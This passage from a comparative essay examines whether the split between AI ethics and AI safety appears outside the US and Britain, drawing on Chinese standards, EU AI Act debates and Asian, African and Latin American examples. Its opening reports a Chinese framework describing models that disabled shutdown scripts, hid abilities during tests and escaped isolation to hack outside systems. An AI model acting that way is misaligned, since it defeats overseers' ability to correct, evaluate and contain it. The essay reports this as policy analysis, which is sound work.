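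The 2026 version covers biased algorithms and models that deceive their testers within about a page of each other. TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of isolation and hacked outside systems. The preface also includes the fear that self-improving AI may develop in ways people can't foresee or control.

The framework also covers risks that neither camp usually studies, including that foreign governments may cut off China's supply of chips through export controls and that AI output may break Chinese law, which can include political speech. In its notes on an earlier TC260 standard for chatbots and similar services, CSET counted more than 30 risks, among them algorithmic bias, copyright infringement and wrong answers to questions about China's political system. A later version, the Standardization Administration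 of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been a national standard since November 2025.

华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) has an interview with Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law. Wen says that the framework isn't binding but that regulators can measure companies against it.

These lists are weak evidence of how the experts relate to one another. A committee can list two risks together even if the experts on each have never met, and leaving one out would only invite complaints. The lists do show that the officials saw no need to choose between the risks.

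### Who does the work in China

The best-known guide to Chinese research on the most advanced AI is *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Concordia AI's staff collected papers with substantial Chinese authorship and looked at the last two or three authors on each, who usually lead the research. They listed a group if one of these people had at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. The number of papers had risen from about six a month in 2023 to nearly 15.

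Concordia adapted its categories from papers by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and it left out work on smaller models. The count therefore shows that some Chinese researchers do what an American would call AI safety, but not that they see themselves as a camp. A search with these categories would find some such researchers in almost any country with good computer science departments. Some of the work would also seem unusual to American safety researchers. Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES benchmark, for example, tests whether a model is harmless and whether it respects Chinese values such as harmony.

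Fu, a Chinese researcher, told the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone that many researchers did safety work mainly out of personal motivation and that it didn't necessarily help their careers.

Influential Chinese experts came to AI safety partly through the West. According to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about the risks of AI in the late 2010s. The 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, where senior Chinese figures took part, then made the subject respectable in China. In February 2025 several institutions, including Tsinghua University, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the British and American institutes. Its leading figures include the former diplomat Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. It mainly represents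 China abroad and doesn't seem to test models itself. Singer and his co-authors think its experts sincerely worry about catastrophic risk, but that the government backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions.

Security officials handle AI safety work within the Chinese state. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 set up an AI safety working group in March 2026, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. One vice-chair comes from the national cyber-emergency team and another from a research institute of the police ministry. People with those jobs in the United States would have little to do with LessWrong.

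It is less clear how high a priority loss of control is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank took the danger seriously but made it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The 2026 framework gives it more space.

In China, ethics review is a separate system with its own rules. Since December 2023, universities, hospitals and companies whose AI research touches on sensitive ethical questions have had to set up review committees. Outside experts must conduct a second review of some projects, including systems that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where health or safety is at stake. An ethics committee in China may therefore review a project that would go to a safety team in the United States. In May 2026 TC260 published guidelines on the "ethics-safety" of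 AI applications. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) lists personal information, automated decisions and intellectual property among their subjects. Most of the subjects would fit FAccT, although a cybersecurity committee wrote the guidelines.

Some individuals also work on both ethics and safety. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped draft the Beijing AI Principles, an ethics code, in 2019. He later signed the extinction statement and now runs an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. Concordia's Duan Yawen co-wrote a paper for FAccT 2026, and her colleague Kwan Yee Ng was a writer on the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. Sorting people by venue or by document would put Concordia's staff in both camps.

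So China seems to have people who work on each set of harms but no public quarrel between them. They may agree, or the state may forbid one side's criticism. Much of American AI ethics consists of criticising the state and the largest companies, and a campaign against police face recognition like the ones in San Francisco or Milwaukee would be dangerous in Beijing. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that some of what the state means by safety would count as unsafe in freer societies. People have some room to object to private companies. In 2019 the law lecturer Guo Bing sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for making visitors scan their faces, and the courts ordered it to delete his data. But nobody in China can set up an equivalent of the AI Now Institute, so the country is a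 poor place to test whether such an institute would fall out with alignment researchers.

### Did two communities form around the AI Act?

The European Union is the better test of whether the division holds, because both sides can speak freely there. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts to write guidelines on "trustworthy AI". The group included consumer and digital-rights advocates, company staff, philosophers, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had helped start Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

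They did disagree about the distant future. Their draft of December 2018 had a section on long-term concerns, such as AI that improves itself without supervision, with a note that the section had proved highly controversial. The final version of April 2019 cut this to a short passage and a footnote noting that many people find superintelligence unrealistic.

One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, described a different division. His job had been to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. His list included state scoring of citizens, a typical worry of AI ethics, and AI that people can no longer understand or control, a typical worry of AI safety. By his account, members from industry wanted the red lines removed, and they succeeded. Metzinger was angry when he wrote this, and other members may remember it differently, but his account is first-hand evidence that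 the group's main dispute was between critics and companies.

The AI Act of 2024 links ethics and safety more closely. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess "systemic risks", and the legal definition covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health and security. Under the Act, a model that discriminates on a huge scale and a model that escapes control can therefore pose the same kind of risk.

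Lobbying over the EU's AI Act was more divided than the Act itself. Groups such as European Digital Rights and AlgorithmWatch concentrated on face recognition, policing and migration, while the Future of Life Institute concentrated on getting the Act to cover general-purpose models. Parliament could adopt both sets of demands, and it adopted a good part of each.

Ethics and safety concerns conflicted when the details of the EU's AI Act had to be written. The European Commission asked independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to draft a code of practice that tells companies how to handle systemic risk. A draft of March 2025 made it optional for companies to assess risks to fundamental rights. Rights groups and several politicians who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission. Under the final code of July 2025, companies must always examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks,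 harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination isn't one of them, although companies must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks.

This looks much like the dispute in the United States and Britain, and it involved places on a short list that companies can't ignore. But the people who complained were mostly legislators and lawyers who wanted the law as it had been passed, and they were not arguing that loss of control is a fantasy.

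The EU's own advisers don't divide into ethics and safety camps. In November 2026 the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group issued a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). They call safety and security absolute prerequisites for AI and want fundamental rights protected throughout. They also ask for independent evaluations and for incidents and near misses to be reported, so the ethics group is using the methods of safety engineers. However, a consensus text by two official bodies is unlikely to show disagreements between them.

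### India, Japan and Singapore

Governments in Asia have mostly adopted the word "safety" and applied it to a wider range of harms than the British and American institutes do. Singer and colleagues note that some safety institutes deal mainly with bias, privacy and harmful content, while others give priority to catastrophe. They also note that India, like Canada and France, built its institute as a network of existing institutions. India's official programme for "safe and trusted AI" has funded work on bias, privacy, explanation and auditing, most of which would count as ethics under Silva and Oduro's narrow definition.

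"Safe and trusted AI" was also one of seven themes at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, part of a series that began at Bletchley with a summit on AI safety alone. Concordia AI attended panels at the India summit on how much AI safety matters to poorer countries, which suggests that its relevance was still debated.

Some Indian researchers have objected to ideas imported from the ethics side too. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 people for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), presented at FAccT. They argue that fairness research assumes Western conditions. If a family shares one phone, for instance, a lender's model that scores a woman on her phone records is partly scoring her husband and children. An audit modelled on *Gender Shades* might also check for bias by skin colour and gender but miss caste.

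Japanese researchers combined AI ethics and AI safety early. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence published ethical guidelines in 2017 that are mostly ordinary professional ethics, but the last article says that an AI must also follow them to become a member of the society. The article may be partly a joke, but it applies one code to engineers and machines, which is roughly alignment through professional ethics. The safety evaluation guide from the government's AI safety institute, founded in 2024, counts fairness, privacy and transparency among the elements of safety.

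Singapore did something similar in 2024, when its media regulator ran an "AI safety red teaming challenge" in which people from nine Asian countries tried to get language models to produce cultural stereotypes. People in San Francisco would have called this an ethics project. The regulator's partner was Humane Intelligence, a non-profit co-founded by Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team.

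### Africa and Latin America

According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, Kenya was the only African country among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and no member was from Latin America. Researchers in both regions have had to work out for themselves what "safety" should mean.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues, uses the word "safety" but changes the risks it covers. Its list includes deepfakes in elections, dependence on foreign companies for data, lack of computing power, job losses and environmental costs. It proposes an African safety institute and safety tests in more than 25 African languages. A keyword search would classify the paper as AI safety because of its title, but a reader judging by its subjects would probably classify it as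 AI ethics.

Both Western camps have followers or partners in Africa. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains Africans to work on questions that include catastrophic risks. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, took on Raesetje Sefala, a South African researcher who uses satellite images to study how apartheid still shapes neighbourhoods. Workers in Nairobi also labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI, and content moderators there voted in 2023 to form a union. These workers belong to neither camp, though they have a direct stake in how companies make chatbots safe.

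The rights tradition seems stronger in Latin America. In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, researchers at the Khipu conference in Uruguay wrote the Montevideo Declaration, which calls for AI to respect human rights and cultural differences and not deepen inequality. In Brazil, campaigners have demanded a ban on police face recognition. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking group that grew out of effective altruism, works on global catastrophic risks. Both sets of concerns therefore have supporters in the region, but these examples give little evidence of how those supporters regard each other.

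### An Anglo-American import?

Scholars outside the United States and Britain have more often criticized AI ethics and AI safety themselves as foreign imports than the dispute between them. Sambasivan and colleagues make this criticism of work on fairness, and Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) compares Western technology companies to colonial powers. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yi Zeng and two others, takes a milder view, arguing that misunderstanding divides East and West more than basic disagreement does. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone, both Cambridge researchers, had made a similar argument about the ethics and safety camps.

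There is good evidence that people carry the two fields abroad. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) presents a white paper that traces worry about AI from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Funding also crosses borders. In 2026, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* carried a notice that Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety, was hiring grantmakers with a China background. FAccT met in Seoul in 2022 and in Rio de Janeiro in 2024.

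But the conferences and funders spread AI ethics and AI safety abroad more reliably than they spread the dispute between them. They can even bring the two sides together, as when Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed both Bengio and Alondra Nelson among the speakers at its Shanghai forum in the summer of 2026. The dispute probably spreads less because it requires two organised groups that want the same thing from the same people. Brussels has two such groups, and something like the American dispute appeared there. In most other places, one or both groups are too small, or a government has already decided what "safety" covers.

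That explanation has little evidence behind it, and most of that evidence is in English. Much of what foreigners know about Chinese safety research comes from Concordia and from think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment, which employs Singer. These organizations want China and the West to talk to each other, so they have a reason to notice what the two have in common. Officials publish documents in English when they want foreigners to read them. Scholars in Brazil or Japan will mostly argue about AI in Portuguese or Japanese, and a search in English would miss those arguments.

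Nobody seems to have measured co-authorship between the two fields in any of these languages. Roytburg and Miller's method would need new keywords, and the obvious Chinese one, *anquan*, would hardly work because it also returns papers on firewalls and coal mine safety.
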